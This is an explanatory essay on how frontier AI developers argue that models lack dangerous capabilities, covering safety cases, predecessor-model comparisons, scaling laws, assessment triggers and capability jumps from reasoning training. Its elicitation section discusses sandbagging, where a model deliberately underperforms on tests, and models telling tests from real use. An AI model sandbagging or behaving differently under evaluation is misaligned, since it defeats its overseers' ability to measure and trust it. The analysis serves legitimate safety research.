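# Capability jumps from reasoning training, inference-time compute and distillation, and what they do to inability arguments

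## What an inability argument is, and the terms it depends on

An inability argument claims that an AI model is too weak to cause a particular serious harm, even without safeguards. Companies that build the most capable models rely on such arguments when they decide whether to release one. Before release, they have to explain why a new model will not help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the simplest explanation is that the model could not do it. They support that explanation with tests, sometimes of an earlier model, combined with an assumption about how much stronger the new one can be. Since 2024, models have improved a great deal through methods that make this assumption harder to defend: training that rewards correct reasoning, more computation at the time of use, and training on the outputs of stronger models.

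Some developers can no longer make an inability argument about biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That doubt is enough to defeat an inability argument, because the developer has the burden of proof.

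### Safety cases

An inability argument usually forms part of a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system will be safe enough in the particular setting where people will use it. The method comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people began to doubt that checking a design against a list of rules made anyone think hard about whether the whole system was safe. Whoever writes a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to convince the reader that it is safe. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do.

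*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for an AI system's safety into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because a credible head of security vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). The infant is harmless wherever the diamond is kept, and an inability argument likewise has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anyone can remove its restrictions.

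Clymer and colleagues set out what a developer must show. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists the strategies someone could use to cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies either. The model must fail these tasks even after further training aimed at passing them, and there must be reason to think that such training brings out what the model can do. The remaining two conditions are harder to test. The model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, whatever people later add to it, and the red team must be about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the model to fail much easier versions of the dangerous task as well, as a margin of safety for what they cannot test.

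They expect inability arguments to stop working eventually, because they think a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, people already make inability arguments implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute adds that confidence in the argument should drop as scores get close to the danger threshold, since small errors in the tests or in the threshold then begin to matter.

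### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers have a standard notation for writing such arguments down. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from Adelard, the firm that developed the notation, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a reference to something like a reliability report, and an argument explains why the evidence, or a set of lower claims, supports the claim above. Nobody can test "the system is adequately safe" directly, so engineers break it into sub-claims, and divide those further, until each one is specific enough to check against evidence.

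Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, list five standard moves for getting from one level to the next. Two of them do most of the work in inability arguments:

- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts. "The model poses no cyber risk" becomes a series of claims, one for each way of attacking. The step holds only if the list is complete.
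- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. "The model is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the model fails this set of test tasks". The step holds only if the tasks and the test conditions resemble the real thing.

The condition attached to each step ("the list is complete", "the tasks are representative") is a side-claim, and it needs its own evidence. Side-claims are easy to overlook. Bloomfield and colleagues say that they often omit side-claims from their diagrams for conciseness, but that a real safety case would have to state and justify them.

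A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot hack into a certain kind of system, and the evidence is its low score on a hacking test. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when somebody gets the same model to break into a comparable system. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as a bug in the scoring script would. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, as when the model did fail the test's tasks but those tasks have little in common with real attacks. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an author can answer a defeater by strengthening the side-claim and the evidence for it.

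### The cyber template, from objective to elicitation

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) used this notation to write out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They offer it as a proof of concept for a hypothetical system and accept that some of its claims could be false in a real case.

The safety case's top-level objective is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues keep "unacceptable" as a qualitative judgement because they do not think anyone can yet evaluate an AI system reliably against a numerical risk threshold. They divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use known methods, and novel ones. Because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, the developer has to monitor the system for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case when something new turns up, and be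 ready to take the system offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a defeater, which is that harm may arrive faster than the monitoring can catch it. If the weights are public, the developer also cannot take the system offline.

For conventional attacks, the next step is a set of risk models, each combining a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, the actor is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The system gives "uplift" if it lets this person perform like someone from a higher tier, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. A developer needs to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system which cannot enable basic attacks is unlikely to enable hard ones. That reasoning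 is less safe for AI than for people, who mostly learn easy things first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

For the next step, the proxy tasks, Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a secret string inside a target system. A computer can mark these, because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. One suite of tasks tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them, and each has a threshold score. The threshold means little unless evaluators know how a non-expert and an apprentice would score with only internet search, and the best way to find out is to test people. Even then, volunteers in a study may not share the motives or constraints of an actual attacker. Another defeater that Goemans and colleagues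 list is that evaluators under commercial pressure have an incentive to pick tasks that the system does badly.

The developer then runs the evaluation, in which the system may work through the tasks alone, with hints from a person, or as part of a human uplift study, a randomised trial of how much better people perform with the system's help. Results can differ between these set-ups. For example, an attacker with some technical skill could build the model into an agent, a program that plans and acts by itself, which might achieve more than the attacker could through a chat window.

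A low score supports the claim only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high one, an effort called elicitation. When the threat is sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to use the best methods available: many rounds of improving the prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, adding software that helps it plan and act (scaffolding), and training it further on examples of success. Testers should stop only when no known technique would predictably yield a large improvement. A test can also mislead because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main evidence against sandbagging is the further training, supported by the scaling trend of the model family. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models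 now distinguish tests from real use more often, so there is more reason to worry about sandbagging than there was in 2024.

How sure can anyone be of a conclusion that rests on so many steps? Barrett and colleagues tried to put a number on it, using an expanded fragment of this template with seven components. If all seven must hold and they are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the separate confidences. With the same confidence *p* in each, that gives

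*p*⁷ ≥ 0.95, and so *p* ≥ 0.993.

To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a developer has to be 99.3% sure of each of the seven components. If the developer is 90% sure of each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 48%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on judgements about uncertain future events, and a full safety case has far more than seven components. Independent lines of argument for the same claim would raise confidence in it. Many safety engineers distrust such figures (in one interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners took a negative view of quantitative methods), but the arithmetic shows how quickly modest doubts about the components reduce confidence in the conclusion.

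### How developers make and run a model

The template treats the model as finished, but the dispute over evidence from earlier models is about how the model was made, which takes a few more terms to describe.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. "Compute" is the amount of calculation used to make or run the model. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

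In **pretraining**, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an immense body of text. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The hypothetical system in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case took 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain.

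**Post-training** is the further training a developer gives the base model, and it has generally used much less compute than pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In **reinforcement learning**, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones, so generating answers takes compute as well as adjusting the weights. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, which lets developers reward correctness directly. **Distillation** trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer uses compute to generate those outputs and train the student on them, but the teacher itself was trained earlier, possibly by another developer.

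**Inference** means using the model after training. Each token the model writes takes compute, so a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before answering uses more compute than one that answers at once. An evaluator has to set a token budget, the largest number of tokens the model may use on one task.

Researchers compare models on **benchmarks**, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, but most comparisons between models rely on them.

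### Why developers turn to older models for evidence

Filling in the template properly for every new model is slow and expensive. Experts have to design and check the tasks, people of known skill have to attempt them to calibrate the thresholds, and testers have to run repeated rounds of elicitation. Goemans and colleagues describe human uplift studies as expensive and methodologically challenging.

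Pretraining seemed to offer a way to estimate what a model could do before anyone tested it. For about a decade, most progress came from larger training runs. As compute grew, models' error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve, and average benchmark scores tended to rise, although scores on single tasks were more erratic. Clymer and colleagues suggest extrapolating capability from training compute as one way to argue that a model will stay below a dangerous level while it is in use. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for later improvements, measured partly in pretraining compute. Further training beyond the buffer, which they set at around 10% of the original amount, would require a new safety case.

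A developer that has thoroughly tested an older model, and has a new one that used only slightly more pretraining compute, could then apply the old result to the new model and save months of work. In the notation, this substitutes "the older model failed the dangerous tasks" for "the new model would fail them", with the side-claim that the difference in pretraining compute is a good guide to the difference in ability.

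## The argument from a predecessor model, premise by premise

This substitution of an older model's test results for tests of a new one is a predecessor argument. Developers seldom write it out in full, but it needs six premises:

1. The developer tested the predecessor well, and the predecessor lacked the capability.
2. One curve links pretraining compute to capability for both models.
3. The new model used only slightly more pretraining compute than the predecessor.
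4. The score that the curve predicts for the new model, plus the error in that prediction, stays below the danger threshold.
5. People will use the new model under the conditions of the test.
6. Nothing that anyone does after release will raise the new model's capability.

Premises 1 to 4 lead to the claim that the new model would fail the dangerous tasks if given them. Premises 5 and 6 are needed to conclude that the model cannot cause the harm in use. All six have to hold, so the multiplication that Barrett and colleagues applied to the cyber template applies here too. If the premises are independent, 95% confidence in each gives only about 74% confidence in all six.

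### What it takes to support each premise

Premise 1 is only as reliable as the elicitation behind the old score. In its evaluation report on Claude 3, Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. In October 2024 it added that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, quotes both admissions but considers it unlikely that better elicitation would have taken the models over a danger threshold. Any such shortfall carries over into a predecessor argument, because the new prediction starts from the old score.

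Premise 2 is the hardest to satisfy. Two models lie on one curve only if everything else that differs between them, such as the training data, post-training or tools, makes little difference to the score. The curve also has to measure abilities relevant to the danger in question, since a curve fitted to coding scores may be a poor guide to abilities in biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracks each category of risk separately, partly because abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate.

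A developer can check premise 3 against its own records of how many FLOP it used. But the premise is easy to satisfy, and confirming it may teach the developer little. If a developer puts an existing base model through a long new course of post-training, pretraining compute does not rise at all, so premise 3 is true however much the model has improved.

Premise 4 requires the developer to estimate the error in its prediction. The old score is uncertain because the test had a limited number of tasks, the slope of the curve is uncertain because it comes from a handful of earlier models, and individual models score somewhat above or below the curve. Premise 5 covers the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts. If testers stopped the model after a set number of tokens and a user lets it use ten times as many, the test result does not establish what the model can do for that user.

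Developers have handled premise 6 by allowing for some improvement after release. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) counted a model as dangerous if post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost could bring out the capability. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), a model's capabilities include whatever people could foreseeably add with fine-tuning and scaffolding. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", so the assessment did not have to rule out a surprising advance. Anthropic also left some headroom in case somebody stole the model or fine-tuned it in the months after testing, but conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

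### Three forms of the argument

The simplest form of the argument is that the new model is smaller than one already known to be safe, and so weaker. This needs no slope, only the assumption that a smaller model is never more capable, which is hard to dispute when the gap in size is wide enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy required no safeguards for models at its lowest safety level, which covered those that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018. Clymer and colleagues likewise think that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though they find it difficult to rule out that later modifications could make a system dangerous.

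The size form is much weaker when a developer compares its current small model with its current large one. Size usually means the number of weights, and a developer can train a small model for longer, on better data, or on the outputs of a larger model. Google notes that model size has no direct relationship to effective compute, the measure it uses to compare models.

In the trend form, the developer uses the curve to predict a score or to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach the danger threshold. *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy text on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes a version of this. Under it, the company would develop scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed set thresholds. The text combines the forecast with tests before deployment, so the safety claim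 does not depend on the trend alone. In 2023, Anthropic also promised to forecast capabilities internally before each training run, but only to inform executives and the board.

Goemans and colleagues use the trend only to support their case against sandbagging. They reason that a sandbagging model could not get past the further training unless its capabilities had jumped suddenly. A developer can look for such a jump by tracking how pretraining loss or task performance changes with model size or compute across the model family. Goemans and colleagues call this "some evidence" against abrupt jumps and do not propose it as a reason to skip testing a new model.

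In the interval form, the developer requires no new full assessment until compute has grown by a set factor since the last one. The developer does not predict a score, but the chosen factor makes sense only if no model can go from safely below the threshold to above it within one interval. This is the form that developers wrote into their policies between 2023 and 2025.

### The scaling laws behind premise 2

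The idea that one curve could cover many models came from experiments between 2017 and 2023. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language, images and speech on growing amounts of data, and found that error fell along a power law in each case. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended this to compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper to which Anthropic linked in its 2023 evaluation rules. For models trained efficiently, their result was roughly

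*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *L* is the loss (the model's error in predicting the next token), *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and 20% more compute cuts it by less than 1%. Some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer had good reason to think that a slightly larger training run would produce a slightly better model.

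Later work strengthened the case for compute and weakened the case for size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Its model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed one with 280 billion that had taken about the same compute to train, so it would have been wrong to infer from Chinchilla's smaller size that it was weaker.

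The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. The second prediction matters more here because a safety case concerns what a model can do, and loss is only indirectly related to that. The report adds that some abilities remained hard to predict.

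In all of these studies, researchers trained models in much the same way at different scales. The results are good evidence that models made by one recipe lie on the same curve. Premise 2 needs more evidence when the developer has changed the recipe, because models made in different ways could lie on different curves, and the scaling laws of this period do not establish how far apart those curves would be.

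### The assessment triggers of 2023–2025

In September 2023, Anthropic used the curve to schedule its evaluations. Evaluations take a long time and a model may improve while they are under way, so the company wanted to avoid overshooting a danger threshold between tests. It committed to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should trigger a warning while a model was still at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold interval, a model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test would still be below the danger threshold at the next.

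OpenAI adopted a tighter rule in December 2023. Two commentaries from the time, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, describe evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted early-warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a critical capability level.

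In October 2024 Anthropic loosened its rule, and it kept the new version through 2025. A model now needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, and Anthropic gave two criteria, of which a model had to meet at least one:

- The model is "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which the company defined as four times or more in effective compute.
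- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated.

Below that standard, "no further testing is necessary", although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment.

| Policy | Effective compute | Time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 6× buffer |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | No fixed interval | No fixed factor |
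| Google, May 2024 | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning | Alarm at least 6× or 3 months early |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to 2025 | 4× | 6 months | Case-by-case judgement |

The meaning of these rules depends on how "effective compute" is defined, and definitions vary. In 2023 Anthropic described it as roughly the compute needed to train the model if pretraining and fine-tuning techniques had not improved, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. In its 2025 policy, an increase of *K* means an improvement "from a pretrained model" on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would have gained from *K* times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. Google's definition uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset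 size, algorithmic progress and compute.

Effective compute is a better measure than raw FLOP because it accounts for improved algorithms, but a developer who measures it during pretraining will miss whatever happens afterwards. Anthropic included the six-month criterion to cover post-training, and explained that it used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for the effect of post-training improvements. The rule therefore rested on an unmeasured assumption that six months of post-training progress would be modest. Because the definition refers to a pretrained model, it is doubtful that the words "automated tests" cover any model that scores much higher, whatever the reason.

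According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic changed the three-month cadence because it had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and better methods. The company dropped the fixed buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large it should be. That is a fair description of the science, but a developer that cannot tell how large a buffer it needs has less reason to rely on long intervals between evaluations.

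*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts six months between tests for now, but argues that a developer should not be comfortable relying on a test from several months ago once models are closer to the danger thresholds and improving faster. Testing the final model before every release, however, delays the release and gives the company an incentive to rush the tests. The commentary also objects that Anthropic promised to check the two criteria only "routinely". Checks at five and a half months and seven and a half months would satisfy that wording but break the intended limit.

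### Findings that developers carried over

Some early uses of the argument had no curve. When Anthropic placed Claude 2 on its safety scale in 2023, it cited evaluations of "a model similar to Claude 2" for biological risks. It thought the same classification was likely right for other leading models of the time. Using one model's results to classify another is only as strong as the similarity between them, which Anthropic's policy does not specify.

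Anthropic cited the fourfold rule in its documents for two later releases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, improved on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model until then. Anthropic wrote in its addendum to the Claude 3 model card that the new model had not reached the fourfold threshold that triggers the full evaluation protocol. In August 2025 the company applied both criteria of the revised policy to Claude Opus 4.1, found that it met neither relative to Claude Opus 4, and cited the clause that makes further testing unnecessary in that case.

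Anthropic ran safety tests on both models, so neither release relied only on the argument from a predecessor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still an awkward case for the rule, which lets a developer release a model better than its previous best without a full assessment if the improvement on the chosen measure is less than fourfold.

OpenAI relied on inability more broadly. It wrote in the 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework* that until then its models' "own limitations" had made it confident that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. That confidence came from evaluations, so this is an ordinary inability argument, whether or not there is a predecessor model to compare against.

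### A worked example

Invented numbers show how much the argument can bear. Suppose testers give a model a set of hacking tasks and treat a success rate of 40% as dangerous. The predecessor scored 20%. A success rate cannot go above 100%, so it is easier to work with the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can rise without limit. Suppose that in earlier models from the same family the log-odds rose by 1.4 for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If the new model lies on the same curve, then

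log-odds(new) = log-odds(old) + 1.4 × log₁₀(*C*_new / *C*_old).

The predecessor's 20% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. With 1.2 times the compute, the new model gains 1.4 × 0.079 = 0.11, which gives −1.28, or a success rate of 22%. With 4 times the compute, it gains 0.84, which gives −0.54, or 37%. It would reach the 40% threshold at about 5 times the compute. A fourfold rule therefore looks safe, since the next full assessment comes due just before the predicted score reaches the threshold. Under a sixfold interval without a buffer, the predicted score would reach 43% before the next full assessment.

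The prediction at 4 times the compute has little room for error, though. If the test had 100 independent tasks, the standard error on the predecessor's 20% is 4 percentage points. If its true success rate is one standard error higher, at 24%, the prediction rises to 42%, which is above the threshold. A slope of 1.63 instead of 1.4 would also be enough to cross it. Premise 4 therefore fails here, even though the central prediction is below the threshold.

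A sixfold buffer of the kind Anthropic used in 2023 would have dealt with this. On the same curve, a model with a sixth of the compute needed to reach 40% would score 18%, so testers would have set the warning level at 18%, and the predecessor would already have reached it. Under the 2025 policy, the outcome would depend on Anthropic's judgement of whether the predecessor was "sufficiently below" the threshold. For a model only just below it, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual factor of four.

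A model can also come close to meeting both criteria in that policy, and the gains then multiply. In 2024 Anthropic estimated informally that post-training improvements multiplied effective compute by 3 a year, on top of factors of 4.2 from more compute and 2.8 from better algorithms. The commentator suspected that 3 was too high. If it was right, six months of post-training multiplied effective compute by √3, or about 1.7. A model just short of both criteria could then have almost 4 × √3, or about 6.9, times the effective compute of the last model assessed. In the example, that raises the success rate to 45%, and the policy would still not require a full assessment.

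When pretraining compute grows 1.2 times, a true starting score of 24% still gives a prediction of only 26%. The slope would have to be about 12.4, nearly nine times the assumed value, for the prediction to reach 40%. The developer therefore barely needs to know the slope when the step is small, which is the predecessor argument's greatest strength. Nearly all the remaining risk is in premise 2. If some change other than pretraining compute adds 0.87 to the log-odds, the new model reaches 40% with only 20% more compute, and the developer could not foresee this by estimating the slope more precisely. Researchers convert such a shift into a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in pretraining compute that would have had the same effect.

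### When the argument is sound

The argument works when the developer has changed little apart from the amount of compute. Suppose a company retrains a model on 20% more text, with the same post-training, and offers it with the same tools and token budget. If the predecessor scored far below the threshold in recent, thorough tests, the company would probably learn very little from repeating months of expert testing. It might do better to put that effort into improving the tests, as Anthropic argued when it moved to a six-month interval.

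American regulators use similar reasoning for medical devices. Under section 513(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technological characteristics differ, the company must supply data showing that it is as safe and effective as the older device, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

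The same-use requirement corresponds to premise 5, and the technology requirement to premise 2. More of the same pretraining would fit the first option. A new kind of post-training is closer to a change in technology, so a developer who followed the device rule would have to provide data on the new model itself. The device rule also lets small differences build up, because a company may compare its device with one that regulators cleared by comparison with a still older device. AI developers can avoid this weakness. Anthropic's fourfold rule compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, so a series of small steps would eventually trigger a new assessment.

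A developer can also test premise 2 before relying on it by running a short set of automated tasks on the new model. In the example, the curve predicts a score of 22%. A result close to that, with good elicitation, would support carrying over the older, more thorough findings. A result of 35% would mean the new model is not on the predecessor's curve, and the developer would have to assess it from scratch.

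## Measuring a capability jump in units of pretraining compute

If a new model scores 35% where the curve predicted 22%, the developer knows that something other than pretraining compute has raised the score. Those 13 percentage points are hard to compare with the fourfold and sixfold intervals in developers' policies. The compute-equivalent gain expresses the difference in the same unit as those intervals. In this example, the older model would have needed about 3.5 times its pretraining compute to reach the new score.

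### From a score to an amount of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the measure as a way to compare very different improvements, such as teaching a model to use a web browser and asking it to reason step by step. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test may represent different amounts of progress, so they converted both into training compute:

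1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute at which a model without the improvement would reach the second score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

The third step needs a curve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, takes the scores of one model family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fits a sigmoid to them. This is an S-shaped curve that relates pretraining compute to score and flattens out at both ends. The straight line in log-odds from the earlier example is a sigmoid too:

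log-odds(score) = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*)

To find *C*′, put the new score on the left and solve for *C*. If the older model lies on the curve, *a* cancels out and

*C*′ / *C* = 10^((log-odds(new) − log-odds(old)) / *b*).

In the example, *b* is 1.4, the predecessor scores 20%, and 40% counts as dangerous. Suppose the developer adds reasoning training, which increases total training compute by less than a fifth, and the new model scores 50%. The log-odds rise from −1.39 to 0, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(1.39/1.4), or about 10. A developer who considered only the increase in compute would have expected a score of at most 22%.

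A tenfold gain is larger than any interval or buffer in the policies of 2023–2025. It would raise a model's score from 18%, the warning level implied by Anthropic's original buffer, to 47%. The predecessor would have to score below about 14% for its successor to stay under the threshold.

Large gains were already common before reasoning models. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. On the example's curve, a fivefold increase is enough to go from 20% to 40%. Fine-tuning a model to use these improvements typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

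### Epoch AI's estimates for early reasoning models

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, and to several later ones. They compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning setting). They repeated the comparison on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME.

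They found similar gains for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, centred on about 10x, depending on the benchmark and on how many tokens the model could use to think. In the example, a 1x gain leaves the new model at 20% and a 100x gain takes it to 80%, so a developer could not use this range to decide whether a model is safe.

Ho and Berg assume, in a note that shows no calculation, that the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more compute to train than their counterparts. Their conclusion would hold even if the true figure were somewhat higher. If the developer had spent 20% more compute on pretraining instead, that would explain a factor of only 1.2, leaving a factor of about 8 unexplained.

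Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also answer without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could divide the gain between training and longer thinking. They found a roughly even split. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain they attribute to training comes from longer answers.

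In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reworked the same data to correct for answer length. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token counts and measured how far below it Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. That gap is the benefit of training when both models write equally long answers. On MATH level 5 it was 6 of the 34 percentage points of total improvement, which leaves 82% to longer reasoning. That share was 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on Mock AIME. Ord measures percentage points and Epoch measures factors of compute, so the two splits are not directly comparable, but Ord's correction is sound. His results also mean that an evaluator who cuts the model off early will miss much of the gain.

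The gains were broad, at least among the benchmarks that Epoch tracks. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks with results for matched pairs of models, and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning helped little on a test of creative writing or on GeoBench, in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that developers find it easier to train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check. They admit this does not explain every case, because reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers.

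### How reliable the factor is

All of these estimates depend on guesses about which base model each reasoning model was built on. Ho and Berg think it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and they had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. If Anthropic also improved the underlying model, the estimated gain from reasoning training includes that improvement. They could not make estimates for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because they had too few data points to fit a curve.

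The method can also count an advantage that the older model already had as a gain from reasoning. Epoch divides by the compute the older model actually used, which may differ from what the curve associates with its score. Suppose the predecessor in the example had scored 25% with an amount of compute that normally gives 20%. The method would still give a gain of 10 for a successor at 50%, although 25% and 50% are only a factor of 6 apart in compute on the curve.

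Other algorithmic progress biases the estimate downward instead. Newer models in a family usually have better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve is steeper than it would be if only compute had changed. A steeper curve implies that less additional compute is needed to match a given rise in score. If compute alone raised the log-odds by 1.0 per tenfold increase instead of 1.4, the jump from 20% to 50% would be equivalent to using 24 times as much compute. Ho and Berg mention this as a reason why they may have underestimated the gain.

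Controlled experiments would remove much of this uncertainty. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes one in which a team at the University of Chicago's XLab trained a version of GPT-2 with and without three well-known algorithmic improvements. Together the improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. However, the model had only 165 million weights, and the team measured loss on text. Only the developer of a frontier reasoning model has the base model, training records and compute to run a similar experiment on it.

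Even a carefully measured gain may not apply to the next model. In a later newsletter on software progress, Epoch AI cites experiments in which the efficiency advantage of the transformer (the design behind current language models) over an older design grew from 6.3x to 26x as compute rose thirtyfold. Reasoning training seems to depend on scale as well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, it was best to use most of it on pretraining, because reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak starting model. With larger budgets, it was better to use a greater share on reinforcement learning. A developer who finds a small gain on a small model therefore cannot assume that the gain will stay small on a larger one.

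The factor can also become very large when more pretraining barely improves a score, because any improvement from another source is then "equivalent" to a huge amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues found this with Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers. They estimated a factor of 1,200,000 on one mathematics benchmark and 6 on another for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits the most common answer. They called some of these figures implausibly high. Ho and Berg add that a very large gain may correspond to a training run that is impossible because there is not enough text.

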